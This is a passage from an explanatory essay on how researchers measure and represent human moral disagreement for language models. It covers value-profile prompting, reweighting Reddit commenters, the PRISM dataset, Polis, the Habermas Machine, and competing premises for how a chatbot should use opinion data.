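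Although the profiles don't contain the human verdict, the average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and the ten most common values' share of mentions fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. On 300 dilemmas that the team had not used to build the list of values, the gap fell from 0.24 to 0.11. This is good evidence that including a variety of values in the prompt produces a spread of verdicts closer to that of humans.

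Russo and colleagues report that the gap on the most divided dilemmas fell from 0.31 to 0.05, which is harder to believe. Even if a model's answer probabilities exactly matched the human split on an evenly divided dilemma, drawing 32 independent answers would leave an average gap of about 0.07 by chance. Perhaps the answers weren't independent, or the published figure is wrong. The method is also sensitive to the setting that controls how far each topic can depart from the overall counts. The chosen value gave a gap of 0.08, and the four others they tried gave gaps between 0.12 and 0.18.

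Most users see one answer, so matching a distribution across 32 answers does little for any single person. The team therefore merged several profiles into one reply, and 100 people compared it with an ordinary reply on five dilemmas each. They rated the merged reply 0.35 points higher on a seven-point scale for reflecting several perspectives. They preferred it overall only 51.6% of the time, which could easily be chance in 500 comparisons, although the researchers report it as statistically significant.

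### Can reweighting turn commenters into a population?

A model that matched r/AmItheAsshole perfectly would still match only r/AmItheAsshole. Pollsters have a standard correction for samples with too many people of one kind, which is to count each group in proportion to its share of the population:

weighted approval = sum over groups of (population share × approval among the group's posters)

Suppose that 80% of the people who judge a story are young and 20% are old, and that 70% of the young people and 40% of the old people approve of what the narrator did. The raw approval rate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 64%. If the population is half young and half old, the weighted rate is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55%.

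The correction assumes that old people who post think like old people who don't. They may not, because an old person who posts on Reddit is likely to be unusual in other ways. If only 20% of all old people approve, and the young posters are typical of the young, the true approval rate is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 45%. Reweighting moved the estimate in the right direction but left it above 50%, so a researcher would wrongly report that most people approve and could not detect the mistake from the forum's data.

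Reweighting also makes estimates less precise. In the 2019 survey of r/AmItheAsshole, 3.4% of respondents were 45 or older. If half the population is that old, each older person's verdict must count about 28 times as much as a younger person's. A thousand commenters would then give about as much information as 131 people sampled in the right proportions, and the 34 older commenters would account for half the result.

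In practice, few researchers could do even that, because most commenters never state their age. Wu and Bodhwani also point out that adjusting the weights cannot restore an answer missing from the dataset.

### Recruiting people instead

Researchers can instead choose the participants. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including census-matched samples from the UK and US. Participants described themselves and their values, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. The researchers asked for some conversations about participants' values and some about subjects that divide their communities, which brought in topics such as abortion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

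Because each rating comes with a profile of the rater, Kirk and colleagues could test how the choice of raters affects which model is picked. They drew small groups from the US sample, let each group choose its favourite model, and calculated how well that model would suit everybody else. Groups of 10 or 20 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that others disliked. Groups of 100 white people picked models that suited the population as a whole at least as well as those picked by representative groups, but suited non-white participants less well.

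No model suited everyone. When the most popular model appeared alongside three others, US participants chose it 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

PRISM's sample is skewed too. The participants all spoke English and did paid tasks online, and they lean white, Western and educated. The dataset records what people think of chatbots' replies rather than of one another's arguments, and the replies' length and formatting affected the scores. Kialo is still the better source for a list of objections to torture.

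Polis, an open-source consultation tool, collects opinions about opinions. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's, but they can't reply. Software then groups people who vote alike, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues adapted this method to find their viewpoints. Polis can also rank statements by agreement across groups:

score = product over groups of (agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2)

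Suppose one group has 800 people and another has 200. If 75% of the large group and 10% of the small one agree with a statement, it has 62% agreement overall and a score of about 0.08. If 60% of each group agree with a second statement, its overall agreement is slightly lower, but its score is 0.36, so Polis ranks it higher. A plain vote count would rank the first statement higher and hide the small group's objection.

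An open Polis link attracts volunteers, just as a debate site does, so organisers have to recruit participants to address the selection problem. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 Americans, who used Polis to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot.

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in the journal *Science* in 2024, is designed to write a statement that a divided group can accept. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several group statements, a reward model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The members then criticise it, and the system writes a revision. British participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

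This produces a position that people on both sides have read and endorsed, which no debate platform records. But a statement can win support by leaving out the point that matters most to one side, and Wu and Bodhwani warn researchers not to assume that consensus methods preserve the spread of opinion. A group of five can also agree on something unfair to people outside it.

### From what people think to what a model should do

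Even if a perfect survey found that 55% of people excuse the parent who won't pay for the brother's degree, the advice a chatbot should give the parent would still depend on how models should use such figures. Wu and Bodhwani treat that question as separate from what people believe.

One possible premise is that a model should mirror public opinion. One argument for this is that a few thousand employees at AI companies have no special moral authority over the hundreds of millions of people who use their products. A model that reflects the public's views at least keeps the employees' views from replacing them. Another argument, which goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, is that a majority can be more accurate than its individual members. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority will be right about 84% of the time.

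Condorcet's result reverses if people are slightly worse than chance, and a widely shared prejudice can easily make them so. If each person is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only 16% of the time. The distributional version of mirroring makes sense for predicting a survey, but it is a strange way to give advice. If 1,000 parents with the same problem asked a model that perfectly matched the distribution, it would excuse about 550 and blame about 450, and which answer a parent got would be a matter of luck.

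Another premise is that a model should weigh the reasons on a moral question and give the conclusion they best support. Opponents of slavery were right even when they were a small minority in many places. A model that mirrored opinion would have rated their view as probably wrong, even though their arguments were better. Weighing reasons could at least have allowed a model to detect this. This approach also respects the person asking, who can examine a reason and reject it but can do little with the percentage of people who hold a view.

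Training a model to weigh reasons is difficult because somebody has to decide which reasons are good. The experts whom Cooper and colleagues assembled agreed on most critiques but split over some that depended on a contested moral premise. A company that trains such a model puts its own judgment, or its raters', into millions of conversations. If that judgment is mistaken, the model will repeat the mistake to everyone who uses it, and its fluency will make the mistake persuasive.

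The third position relies on a fair procedure instead of settling who is right. People who disagree deeply about morality still have to live under common rules, and they often accept a decision they dislike if they had a fair say in it, as most losing voters do after an election. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued similarly in 2020 that the task is to find principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can endorse as fair, not to identify the true morality. Polis and the Habermas Machine are early attempts at parts of such a procedure.

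But people also disagree about what is fair. Suppose one policy for a chatbot satisfies 90% of a large group and 20% of a small one, and another satisfies 70% of the large group and 60% of the small one. If the large group is 80% of the population, the first policy satisfies 76% of people and the second 68%. The first is better under a rule that maximises overall satisfaction, and the second is better under a rule that protects the worst-off group. Choosing between these rules is a moral decision. A fair procedure can also produce a cruel result, especially for people who had no part in it, such as children or foreigners.

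Users disagree about how important it is for a model to reflect their values. When Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate this from 0 to 100, the answers averaged 54 and varied widely. Ratings for qualities such as being factual and helpful averaged between 86 and 89.

The three premises conflict less if they govern different tasks. Somebody who asks what Americans think about torturing prisoners wants an accurate report of opinion, which calls for a survey. A company deciding whether its model may help interrogators at all is making a rule for people who disagree, so it has good reason to use a procedure they could accept. The parent deciding about the brother's degree needs the considerations on each side and an honest account of how strong they are. Debate data is most useful for this last task, where the number of commenters on each side matters much less than what they wrote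 about what the parent might owe the brother and the children.
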